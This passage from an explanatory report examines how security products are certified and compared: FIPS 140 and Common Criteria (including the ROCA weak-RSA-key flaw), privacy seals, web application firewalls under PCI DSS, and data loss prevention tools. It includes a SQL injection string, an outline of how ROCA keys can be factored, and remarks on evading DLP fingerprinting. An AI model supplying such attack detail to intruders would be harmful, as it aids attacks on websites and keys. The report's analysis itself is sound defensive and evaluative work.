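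Part of the test has a definite answer, because an encryption algorithm always turns the same inputs into the same output. A lab can run the module on prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the known correct ones. NIST made this check compulsory for every approved algorithm on a module's certificate, but warned that passing it was not enough to validate the module. The scheme has four security levels. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, the current version, FIPS 140-3, adds tests at the higher levels for attacks that extract secrets without opening the device, for instance by measuring its power use.

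Common Criteria checks much more, such as who may log in and whether a device keeps its settings after a restart, but few of these checks have a known answer. Most security requirements are about what a product must refuse to do, and Patel explains that refusals are hard to document. For example, when an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed, but not why.

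Random numbers are hard to test under both schemes. An encryption key has to be unpredictable, so labs can't check it against a correct answer written in advance. They instead analyse the source of the randomness, which can take more raw data than the device can store.

### Vendors choose and pay the evaluator

Anderson, who had applied the lemons argument to security products, also criticised the certificates. According to Patel's summary of two papers by Anderson and colleagues, the vendor chooses and pays the lab, which creates a market for lemons. A lab that finds more faults than its rivals can expect to lose business. One of the papers describes a certified terminal for entering card PINs that an attacker could defeat by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

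Government validators are supposed to prevent lenient evaluations, and NIST inspects the American labs every year. But buyers cannot judge how well this oversight works, because the labs' full reports are confidential.

In 2006, officials told GAO that evaluators in the American scheme found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. At a hypothetical $300,000 per evaluation, each fix would cost at least $100,000. A vendor could also pass by withdrawing a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, but 10 complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, and 7 could not find products they needed on the list.

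GAO also found that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. The labs knew which flaws they had found, but their confidentiality agreements with vendors made it hard for officials to collect this information. The Defense Department agreed to gather it and said it had already started. Shapiro, quoted in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), thought evaluation was no worse than any other inspection process, but "not cost-effective".

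### Privacy seals that attracted worse websites

Website privacy seals show what can happen when a certifier depends on applicants' fees and checks very little. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studies TRUSTe, which let websites display its seal if they accepted its privacy rules and paid a fee of up to $7,999 a year. A smaller rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely.

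Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program the sites offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
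| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites get it more often than bad ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

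Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worse sellers are the ones who apply. A seal that is easy to get is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The respectable early members had probably given the seal a good name, which later members could exploit. TRUSTe earned a fee from each site it accepted and nothing from those it refused. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response.

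TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Neither claim contradicts Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules were about privacy policies, and a site could obey them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Visitors, however, seem to have taken the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

The evidence for BBBOnLine is weaker than it looks in the table. It is based on three bad sites, and the advantage disappeared among sites with sign-up forms or downloads. BBBOnLine later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

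A Common Criteria certificate costs far more than a privacy seal and involves real testing, so a bad vendor cannot get one as easily. But vendors could still make the test easier by claiming less.

### Protection profiles

The main reform gave vendors less control over the security target. A protection profile is a shared list of requirements for one type of product. In 2006, American vendors could choose whether to use one. The American scheme has since dropped the seven levels, and labs now evaluate every product of a given type against the same profile, using prescribed tests. The 2022 revision of Common Criteria added this approach, known as exact conformance, to the international standard.

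This deals with part of the criticism. Vendors can no longer pass by claiming less than their rivals, and labs have less room to be lenient when the profile sets out each test. But vendors still choose and pay the lab, and labs make only a modest search for unknown weaknesses. Patel, who did little of this work personally, says labs search public sources for known flaws that might affect the product and then try them out. They assume an attacker with limited time and standard equipment.

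The prescribed tests are also easier to run on some functions than on others. An evaluator can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections, but may have trouble making it start connections of its own. The certificate does not show which functions the lab tested thoroughly. A buyer comparing two certified firewalls learns that both met the same minimum, but not which one protects better.

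### The ROCA flaw

A higher evaluation level does not guarantee that a lab will find a serious flaw. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that widely used Infineon chips were producing weak encryption keys, a flaw that became known as ROCA. Devices containing the faulty software had FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates at level 5 or above.

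The keys were for RSA, an encryption method that relies on two large secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product, N, is public. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can forge the owner's signature and read the owner's messages, but this is infeasible if the primes are large and random. Infineon's software library, probably to save time on slow chips, built every prime in the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

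Here M is a fixed number, the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary from one prime to another. Because M is almost as large as p, the library was choosing from only about 2⁹⁹ possibilities for a 512-bit key, instead of 2²⁵⁶.

An attacker can exploit this with a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which recovers a whole prime from about half of its digits. Someone who guesses a correctly knows the remainder when p is divided by M. This is as useful as knowing most of p's digits, so Coppersmith's method can then find k. For a common 2,048-bit key, a has about 2²⁵⁵ possible values, far too many to try. The researchers cut the number of guesses to about 2³⁴ by replacing M with a smaller number that divides it. In the worst case, the attack would take one processor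 core 141 years, or a thousand cores about seven weeks.

Weak keys were easy to recognise, because dividing N by M also leaves a power of 65537 as the remainder. Nemec and colleagues found that 71,417 of 130,152 randomly chosen Estonian citizens had weak keys on their identity cards. They also found weak keys in 10 of 41 laptops, and estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

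Evaluation missed the flaw partly because the library did its arithmetic correctly. The primes were real primes and the keys worked, so a comparison with known answers would have found nothing. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), by the security company RSA, explained that certification concerned whether Infineon had implemented its functions securely. The evaluation also never covered whether the fast way of finding primes was itself secure.

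Nemec and colleagues also blame secrecy. Infineon submitted the library for certification without its source code, and the certification rules gave credit for keeping a design hard to obtain. The researchers didn't see the code either, but they worked out the formula from statistical oddities in large numbers of keys exported from the cards. A lab could have noticed the same oddities, but had no reason to look for them under its instructions.

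The certificates helped somewhat in tracing the damage afterwards. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. But tracing took expertise. A notice to EU members named two affected products in June 2017, but the Estonian government did not realise until September that its own cards, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, were at risk.

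### Delays and lapsed certificates

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and the patched version, which isn't certified. Vendors can get minor changes approved through a maintenance procedure, but Patel points out that patches come out faster than the procedure can approve them. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products with known vulnerabilities. One report, issued three years after certification, covered fixes for three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In another case, the product kept a vulnerable feature and users were told to leave it switched off.

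Certificates also expire after a fixed period. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that most countries list a product for five years and the United States for two. At the end of 2021, 1,619 certificates were current and 3,226 were archived.

FIPS 140 has the more visible delays. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020, as the agency began to accept modules under FIPS 140-3. Under the procedure in NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a lab's report waits until the lab has paid a fee and a reviewer is free. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module on sec-certs, a tracking website that grew out of the study by Janovsky and colleagues, shows that the module spent 341 days in the queue, from June 2025 to May 2026, 250 of them waiting for its review to begin. A vendor that releases a new version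 every three months would have released three more in that time. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a security vendor's guide, tells buyers to check that the certificate matches the exact version they run.

On 21 September 2026 every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate moved to a historical list, as Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* reports. Under NIST's announced rules, agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but may not choose them for new ones. A vendor still waiting for a FIPS 140-3 certificate could therefore no longer sell its module for new government systems, even though the module was as secure as it had been the day before.

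## Web application firewalls: bought to satisfy a card-payment rule

Governments make their agencies buy certified products. The payment card industry instead made online shops and other businesses that handle card data install web application firewalls (WAFs), without certifying any. A WAF inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. An ordinary network firewall has to let visitors' requests through to the site and usually does not examine what they contain.

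### How a WAF decides

Many websites keep user accounts in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, give the example of a login page that inserts whatever the visitor types into this query:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '$user' AND password = '$passwd'`

The database should return a record only if the name and the password both match. In a SQL injection attack, an attacker might type `admin'-- ` as the username. The quotation mark ends the name, and the two hyphens make the database treat the rest of the line as a comment, so it skips the password check and returns the administrator's record.

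A WAF compares each request with patterns typical of such attacks. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source WAF, takes its patterns from the free OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), which Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have also built into their commercial WAFs, according to *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023). Each rule that matches adds between 2 and 5 points to the request's score, and the WAF blocks the request once the score reaches a threshold. The CRS project recommends a threshold of 5, so a request can be blocked for matching a single 5-point rule, such as the one that detects comment marks common in SQL injection. Customers can set a higher threshold. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a request that scores 26 triggers a response at a threshold of 25 but would pass at 40.

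Harmless text can match the same patterns. A CRS user reported that thousands of requests containing SQL had passed the filter, and OWASP CRS (2025) describes a developer's experiment with a rule that looked for "select" with "where" anywhere after it. That rule would also match "Please select a branch where I can collect my order" in a shop's contact form. The WAF has no access to the site's code, so it cannot determine whether the database will run the text as a command or only store it. In an example from OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning*, a user whose password is "/bin/bash", the name of a common program, would set off an alarm at every login.

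### Sensitivity settings in the Core Rule Set

The CRS has four sensitivity settings, called paranoia levels. Each level keeps the rules of the level below and adds more. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1 for everybody with a website and warns users of level 4 to expect many false positives.

Scano and colleagues measured this trade-off with 5,000 SQL injections and 5,000 harmless queries. At each level, they adjusted the threshold until the filter flagged 1% of the harmless queries, then counted the attacks it caught. They also used machine learning on 40,000 other examples to give the same rules new point values.

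| Level | Intended use | SQL injection rules | Detection rate, standard points | Detection rate, learned points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any website | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | Real user data | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 3 | Online banking | 58 | 68.55% | 99.35% |
| 4 | "Crown jewels" | 60 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

With the standard points, the stricter levels catch fewer attacks than level 1 when false positives are held to 1%. At a fixed threshold they would catch at least as many, but their extra rules also match harmless queries. The researchers therefore had to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 1%, and more attacks then stayed below it. The learned points solve most of this problem by reducing the weight of rules that often match harmless text. But the test queries came from the same collection as the training examples, so the filter would probably do worse against an attacker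 with new methods.

Most companies tune a WAF by hand. They read its logs, find the false alarms and write exclusions, which switch off a rule, and the protection it gives, for a particular page or form field. In an exercise in netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, 10,000 harmless requests at level 4 produced more than 27,000 false alarms, because one request can match several rules. OWASP CRS (2026) advises companies that retune from scratch to run the filter for at least two weeks without blocking anything, and says that tuning level 4 can take many weeks. It also warns that companies that skip this work may end up disabling the rules altogether. Some vendors that build the CRS into their products don't let customers change the level.

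A company that leaves the filter at its default still gets some protection. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), researchers attacked a test website with Burp, a tool that searches websites for flaws. ModSecurity at level 1 detected 792 of the 901 SQL injections, or 87.9%. The researchers had no reason to tune it, because they were using it as a baseline for their own system, which scored 96.9%.

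### Requirement 6.6

The pressure to buy WAFs came from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which businesses that handle card data must follow. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up the council that maintains it. From 30 June 2008, requirement 6.6 of the standard required these businesses either to have a specialist organisation review their custom website code for common vulnerabilities or to install a WAF.

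In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, Ristic (2008) predicted that most organisations would choose a web application firewall (WAF) because a code review was slow and expensive. WAF sales were already rising, partly because of the PCI standard. Ristic had founded ModSecurity and made a living from WAFs, but he feared that companies would install them and then not use them. He wanted the standard to require continuous use. SC Media reported that some in the industry boasted that a WAF was the best way to comply.

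The PCI Security Standards Council tried to correct this in *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008). It explained that installing a WAF did not in itself assure compliance, because a business also had to position, configure and monitor it properly. The council also made application review, the alternative to a WAF, cheaper by accepting automated scans and reviews by qualified staff from outside the development team. It preferred that businesses do both, but recognised that many could not afford to.

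Since 31 March 2025, Requirement 6.4.2 in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has made an automated tool compulsory for public websites, and it lists a WAF as an example. SiteWall's *PCI DSS 4.0 Compliance Deadline* (2025), an advertisement for WAFs, counted down the last 14 days before the requirement took effect.

### What the assessor checks

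The council's stated aim is to protect websites "in real time against malicious attacks". To comply, a business needs a tool running in front of the site that is up to date and keeps logs. The tool must either block attacks or raise an alert that staff investigate immediately. The assessor examines the tool's settings and logs and interviews the staff responsible.

The rule requires more than installing a web application firewall (WAF), but it doesn't require any particular detection rate, and the assessor doesn't have to test the WAF with any attacks. A WAF that only raises alerts can comply while letting every attack through, provided that somebody investigates the alerts immediately, which is hard if most of them are false. The standard separately requires penetration tests, which may reveal a weak WAF but don't give buyers a way to compare products.

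The rule therefore gives a business a reason to buy a WAF, but hardly any reason to buy a good one. A filter at sensitivity level 1 and a well-tuned one at level 3 both satisfy the assessor. False alarms block paying customers, so a business that cares only about passing will prefer the less sensitive setting. The government purchase rules at least required a laboratory to examine the product first.

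### Early comparisons

Buyers who wanted a good WAF could at first consult a checklist. The Web Application Security Consortium, a group of practitioners, published the Web Application Firewall Evaluation Criteria (WAFEC) in 2006, and the PCI council later recommended it as further reading. WAFEC lists features to ask about, such as which protocols a product supports, how it detects attacks and what it logs, but it contains no test results. ICSA Labs, which grew out of the NCSA that had certified antivirus products, also certified WAFs, but its certification was pass or fail and did not rank them.

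In 2011 the security specialist Larry Suto tried to measure the difference. According to Help Net Security's *Effectiveness of web application firewalls*, he put eight products through two tests each. Some were WAFs and others were intrusion prevention systems, which block attacks on networks more generally. Suto concluded that the best defence was to have professionals train the WAF and then add filters generated automatically from a scan of the website. Imperva, whose WAF did best, reported that most of the tuned WAFs blocked more than 60% of what a vulnerability scanner sent them, but that many had needed extensive tuning.

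Imperva complained in *Bringing a Gun to a Knife Fight* that a comparison by NSS Labs had given too little credit for a low false positive rate. The complaint was self-interested, but it was reasonable for the same reason that AV-Comparatives counts false alarms.

Rich (2010), an analyst at the research firm Securosis, also investigated whether WAFs were useful or just something companies bought "to get the auditors off our backs", and concluded, as the title *Web Application Firewalls Really Work* indicates, that they did work. Securosis' *Pragmatic WAF Management* later attributed most disappointment with WAFs to customers managing them badly. That would explain why companies with the same product could disagree about whether it was any good. The security vendor Alert Logic distributes the paper, and vendors have an obvious interest in blaming customers.

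### SecureIQLab's tests

SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Texas, now publishes the most regular comparisons. It tests cloud services that protect both websites and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. For its *Cloud WAAP v3.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* (2024), the lab used more than 3,500 attacks and more than 6,500 harmless requests. It attempted to test 15 products and published scores for 12. For the other three, from Akamai, Fastly and Radware, the results table shows only "Contact SecureIQLab", so readers cannot tell whether those products did badly or never completed the test.

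Security scores ranged from 64.8% for Airlock to 98.8% for Imperva, a much wider spread than in recent antivirus tests, and buyers can learn something from it. But the score is not simply the share of attacks blocked. The report's statistical appendix implies that Airlock missed fewer attacks than Amazon's AWS product, which scored 83.1%. This is probably because the lab combines several categories of attack into one score, so a product that fails in a small category can lose many points.

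The false positive test barely separated the products. All 12 let through at least 99.9% of the harmless requests, which simulated shoppers browsing a site normally. Shoppers rarely type anything that resembles SQL. A programming forum, or a site with large free-text forms, would receive many more harmless requests that are hard to tell from attacks.

In August 2026 the lab published the results of version 5.0, which covered 12 products and added attacks on AI applications. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) confirms that the test complied with the AMTSO standard. Only Imperva took part as a formal participant. SecureIQLab (2026) says it paid for the test itself and that vendors had no influence on the results. Some of the scores, as resellers, analysts and vendors have reported them, are:

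| Product | Security score, 2024 | Security score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 98.8% | 100% |
| Harness | Not listed | 99.8% |
| F5 | 98.5% | 92.7% |
| Akamai | Not published | 90.9% |
| AWS | 83.1% | 76.3% |
| Cloudflare | 81.8% | 60.9% |

The lab changed its attacks for 2026, so that year's lower scores don't show that the products got worse. It used fewer attacks (1,608) and fewer harmless requests (1,487), according to Softprom's *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP Report* (2026). Softprom distributes four of the products. Its headline called AWS and Cloudflare "also among the leaders", but its text places Cloudflare in the "Upcomer" category, the lowest of the lab's four.

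SecureIQLab also runs commissioned tests, which the vendor of a tested product pays for. Its *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025) names Akamai as the client on its title page and ranks Akamai first, ahead of three rivals. CIO's advertisement of the same title put Akamai's lead over AWS at 109%, which means that AWS scored less than half as much. In the lab's self-funded test a year later, Akamai's lead over AWS was 19%, while its lead over Cloudflare had grown from 40% to 49%. The two tests used different attacks, so these figures show how much the size of a lead depends on the choice of test, but they do not prove that the client got favourable treatment. A vendor can also decide which result to advertise.

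Configuration remains the largest uncertainty for buyers. SecureIQLab's 2026 timetable set aside March for vendor deployment before testing began in April, so the scores may reflect a more careful set-up than an ordinary customer would manage. The lab partly addresses this with a "Secure-by-Default" badge. According to SecureIQLab's *It’s not magic, our quadrant is created with science*, the badge is only for products that stop the most common threats without extra configuration. AWS received it with a security score of 76.3%.

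### Sales, protection and time to repair

The card industry's rule almost certainly increased sales. Ristic saw this happening, even though it counted against Ristic's own argument, and making a purchase compulsory could hardly have done anything else. The effect on protection is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have compared breach rates between similar businesses that chose a WAF and a code review respectively.

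The firewall probably helped somewhat. A default filter that stops nearly 90% of a scanner's SQL injections is much better than nothing for a shop with badly written code, as long as the filter blocks attacks rather than just raising alerts. It is weaker against a persistent attacker. If each variant of an attack independently had the 12.1% chance of getting through seen in the Burp test, an attacker who tried ten would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

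Defenders of WAFs reply that even an imperfect filter can block attempts to exploit a known flaw during the weeks a company may need to write, test and install a repair. F5 and other vendors call this virtual patching. It can work much better than general filtering, because the company knows what it is protecting. If the flaw is in a field for order numbers, a rule that accepts only digits there will stop `admin'-- ` and every variant of it, with few false alarms.

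This is a good argument for owning a WAF and having somebody who can write rules for it. It is less convincing as a defence of the mandate, because an assessor can approve a business that has never written a rule. It also assumes that the business will go on to repair the flaw, which it may put off if the filter seems to be working. In 2008 the PCI council itself said that finding and correcting flaws before a site goes online can protect it as well as a WAF, or better. Under requirement 6.4.2, a business that does this still has to run a WAF.

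## Data loss prevention: a category without a common test

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data leaving an organisation by email, web upload, USB stick or printer, and blocks or reports anything that looks confidential. Magazines and laboratories have occasionally compared DLP products, but no laboratory seems to have published scores regularly, as some do for antivirus products.

### How DLP recognises confidential data

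DLP software has to open a file before it can analyse its contents. Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution* gives the example of a spreadsheet inside a Word document inside a zip archive, where the product must unpack each layer. Most products then combine several methods of analysis.

The most common method is to search for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row. Pattern rules run fast and usually come with the product, but they also match a lot of harmless text.

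With exact matching, the product loads a company's own records from a database and raises an alarm only when an outgoing message contains one of them. It raises very few false alarms, and it can ignore an employee who buys something online with a personal credit card. But if it loads the records once a night, it will miss data about any customer who signed up since the last load.

Document fingerprints protect text that has no fixed format, such as a business plan. The product calculates a code (a hash) from a short stretch of the document, moves along a few characters and calculates another, until it has covered the whole text. It does the same with outgoing messages and looks for matching codes, so it can recognise a single paragraph pasted into a chat. Standard phrases that also occur in harmless documents cause false alarms. The method is also trivial to evade. Securosis notes that it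 fails even against ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet.

Trained classifiers learn from example documents and flag others that resemble them. They suit material that changes too quickly to fingerprint, such as a large store of engineering plans. They need many examples, and they miss some secrets and flag some harmless files.

### The Luhn checksum

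DLP products use the Luhn checksum to reduce false alarms from card-number patterns. Card issuers use the same checksum to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

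For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10. One in ten random 16-digit numbers therefore passes. Suppose that a shop emails 10,000 customers a confirmation containing a 16-digit order number:

| Rule | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|
| Any 16 digits | 10,000 |
| Passes the Luhn checksum | 1,000 |
| Passes, and begins with 4, as Visa numbers do | 100 |
| Matches one of a million customers' card numbers | 0.000001 |

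If the same emails contain 20 real card numbers, the Luhn rule produces about 1,020 alarms, of which 2% are real. Vendors often also require context, such as a name and address near the number, but an order confirmation contains those too. The third rule works only if the order numbers are random and the shop doesn't care about other cards. Exact matching almost eliminates false alarms but misses every card number that isn't in the database.

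### Tests that came and went

The testing company Tolly Group measured these errors early on. Its June 2007 *RSA DLP Network Competitive Evaluation of Content Detection Accuracy* measured both the detection rate and the share of flagged documents that were really sensitive. A university expert wrote the test cases, which Tolly did not show to the vendors. But RSA paid for the test, and the only rival product was a Symantec appliance that also filtered spam and viruses.

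Magazines ran broader comparisons. Network Computing's *DLP Rolling Review* (2009) covered six vendors in six months and picked different winners for different uses. RSA and Symantec were best at finding confidential data across a company, Safend at controlling USB ports and other connections, and Sophos at controlling applications. The reviewers could not name a winner for fingerprinting because every product coped with their "rudimentary attacks", though a harder test might have separated them.

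A Network World test that TahawulTech reprinted was more systematic. The reviewers tried to move protected files off a computer by about ten routes, including USB stick, webmail and printer, in 588 combinations of file, route, operating system and product. Trend Micro's LeakProof blocked 76% and Websense's Data Endpoint 68%. A third product, from Identity Finder, could not block anything and got no score. The magazine had invited 14 more vendors, including Symantec, McAfee and RSA, and all declined.

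Network World's *DLP tools deliver strong endpoint protection* (2012) tested products from five vendors, after six others declined to take part. According to the copy in Computerworld, the products passed nearly every test, although three at first let sensitive files out through the Chrome browser. The reviewer found the products so alike that buyers should consider market share, reputation and total cost, which would largely lead them to follow other buyers' choices.

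Later reviews measured even less. SC Media's *Data leakage prevention (DLP)* picked three products in advance as the best and found them "quite similar and first-rate". SC Media's *SC Product Reviews*, from March 2020, endorsed all six products it reviewed and gave no detection rates in its overview.

Tolly had meanwhile written a "Common Test Plan" for DLP, which could have become the shared test the category lacked. Tolly's *Trend Micro DLP5 vs. McAfee Host Data Loss Prevention 3* used the plan, but Trend Micro paid for that comparison and said that Symantec and Websense had declined to take part. Symantec separately paid Tolly to compare a Symantec product with McAfee's.

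Laboratories still test security products from companies that sell DLP, but often for something other than preventing leaks. Zscaler's *Highlights from the SSE Threat Protection Test from NSS Labs* advertises a 2026 score of 98.85%, but this is the average of the product's block rates for malware and exploits, so it does not cover leaks. *Scalable Discovery and Continuous Inventory of Personal Data at Rest* (2022) reported that nobody had published a meaningful evaluation of Amazon's or Google's DLP services.

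### Why a shared test is hard

A virus is harmful to almost everyone who receives it, so antivirus labs can test every product on the same samples. There is no equivalent set of secrets for testing data loss prevention products, because what counts as secret depends on the company. A price list, for example, may be public at one company and confidential at its competitor.

An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of files. In the 588-part test, LeakProof blocked 100% of patient and card data but only 29% of legal documents. If nine in ten of a hospital's confidential files are patient records and the rest are legal documents, those rates imply that LeakProof would block about 93% of its leaks. It would block about 36% for a law firm with the opposite mix, and neither buyer could work out its own rate from the published overall score of 76%.

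Results also depend on how the customer sets up the product. Securosis' *Understanding And Selecting A DLP Solution* describes clients who complained about false alarms but had not switched on features they had already paid for, which would have improved accuracy. In the same Network World test, Websense's product scored zero for preventing copying to shared network folders, because blocking that route would also have cut off Windows' own file manager. A tester who accepted that side effect would have reported a different score.

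The person or program moving the data also matters. A careless employee who attaches the wrong file makes no effort to hide it, but a dishonest one can rewrite a document or photograph the screen, and malware can encrypt a file before sending it. The Network World reviewers thought that a determined user could probably get around many of the blocks and that preventing accidents was the more realistic aim. A tester also needs to know the company's rules to say which messages the product should stop, since an accountant may be allowed to send a payroll file to the auditors but not to a friend.

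Despite these difficulties, it is possible to test how well products protect data that many buyers hold. AV-TEST, the antivirus lab, did this with seven types of German personal data. In its *Personal Identifiable Information Protection*, Kaspersky's product detected all the sensitive data with no false alarms, while the protection built into Microsoft's Office 365 found just under 25% of it in three of the seven types. Differences that large would be useful to a buyer, but Kaspersky commissioned the test, so a buyer should want to see the same method applied by somebody with no stake in the result.

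Vendors' refusals were probably as much of an obstacle as the test method. These magazines relied on invitations, and most of the companies they invited declined. An antivirus lab working under AMTSO's standard, by contrast, can test a product even if its vendor asks to be left out.

### Analyst rankings

Buyers turned instead to research firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC, which rank vendors for their clients. Gartner's best-known format, the Magic Quadrant, charts vendors by their vision and their ability to carry it out. Gartner's 2008 report on DLP listed 16 products, up from nine a year earlier (Luft, 2009, *Data Leakage Prevention*). To be listed, a product needed certain features, such as complete monitoring of network traffic.

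Jaquith, then an analyst at Forrester, explained in 2009 how the firm compiled its ranking, the Wave. The previous edition had used 56 criteria covering features, strategy, price and customer references. For the new edition, the analysts would draft new criteria, hear vendor briefings, watch demonstrations, do desk research and check the facts. Jaquith wanted fewer questions about whether a vendor had a particular device and more about problems such as an employee emailing a spreadsheet full of personal data. The new Wave would include about eight vendors, mostly household names. A small company with a feature "that nobody else has" was unlikely to get in without significant revenue.

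IDC works similarly. In *IDC MarketScape*, Glenn (2025) ranked nine DLP vendors on their current capabilities and their plans for the next three to five years. IDC bases the scores on surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and customers' experiences, and calls the result its "judgment". To be included, products needed at least $15 million in revenue in 2023, and Glenn acknowledges that this and other conditions excluded some very capable ones.

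These methods can show whether a vendor is likely to survive and whether its customers are satisfied. They do not measure how many leaks each product stopped and missed. The revenue thresholds also make it hard for a new vendor with better detection to become known, because it must already sell widely to appear in the ranking that would help it attract buyers.

Many analyst firms sell research and advice to the vendors they rank, and vendors commonly buy the right to distribute a favourable report. Netskope distributes the part of IDC's report that names it a leader. Broadcom, which owns Symantec's DLP product, distributes Radicati Group's *Data Loss Prevention* (2025) under licence. Vendors also sponsor buying guides. Websense sponsored the paper that Securosis made from its explanation of DLP methods, as Rich (2007) disclosed in *Whitepaper*.

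SoftwareReviews' *Data Loss Prevention* says that analyst opinion is opaque and open to vendor pressure, "financial or otherwise". SoftwareReviews sells a rival ranking based on user reviews. Analysts have answered this criticism mainly by describing their safeguards. Rich said that the sponsored paper's content was independent and that SANS, a security training organisation, had reviewed it. Forrester lets clients change the weight of each criterion, and Jaquith invited the public to suggest new ones. Radicati tells readers to treat its ranking as one source among many and does not guarantee its accuracy.

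Those answers may well rebut an accusation of dishonesty, but they don't help a buyer who wants to know a detection rate, since an analyst with no financial ties would not know it either. User reviews don't supply it, because users rarely see what a product missed. The reviews may not even compare similar products. SoftwareReviews lists a backup suite among its DLP winners, and G2's *Best Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Software*, which says it accepts no paid placement, names a network firewall as the leader.

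Gartner stopped publishing its Magic Quadrant for DLP in 2018 and replaced it with a Market Guide, which describes the market without placing vendors on a chart. In a blog post for the vendor Zscaler, *What Happened to the Gartner DLP Magic Quadrant?*, Koenig (2019) explained that the market had matured and vendors' positions were hardly changing.

### Compliance templates

Many buyers also look for templates, which are ready-made policies for particular rules, such as the American health privacy law HIPAA or the card industry's PCI DSS. Trend Micro's product had just over 100 templates in Network World's 2012 test, and Websense's had more than 1,600 predefined policies. Templates save a company weeks of writing rules. But it is easier to count them than to check that they work, and one good template for card numbers is more useful to a shop than hundreds for foreign regulations.

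Compliance also changes what a customer needs from the product. Glenn reports that most DLP serves privacy and compliance requirements, and that many organisations now treat blocking as secondary to collecting evidence of violations, which they use to retrain or reprimand employees. Such a company can be satisfied with a product that produces good reports, even if plenty of data gets out.

Official certificates do little to help buyers judge DLP products. Fidelis announced the first Common Criteria certificate for a DLP product in *Fidelis XPS Receives Common Criteria Security Certification* (2008), and Symantec's DLP 25.1 now has one at level 2, but neither certificate shows how many of a customer's secrets the product would catch.

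### A buyer's own trial

Securosis concluded that even the best engineer could not predict which product would work best on a company's live content, and that the company would have to test. For a trial, the company first decides which data is confidential and who may send it where. The tester then plants invented records and tries to send them out by every route employees use. DLPTest's *Does your DLP actually work?* recommends card numbers that pass the Luhn checksum, along with made-up customer records and source code in the company's own formats. It warns against using real data, which could leak during the test.

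The company can use the planted records to count misses. To count false alarms, it can run the product on ordinary traffic with blocking turned off and have staff check what gets flagged. Suppose the product misses 20 of 200 planted records and wrongly flags 30 of 10,000 ordinary messages. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.3%. If the company sends 50,000 messages a day, staff will have to review about 150 false alarms daily.

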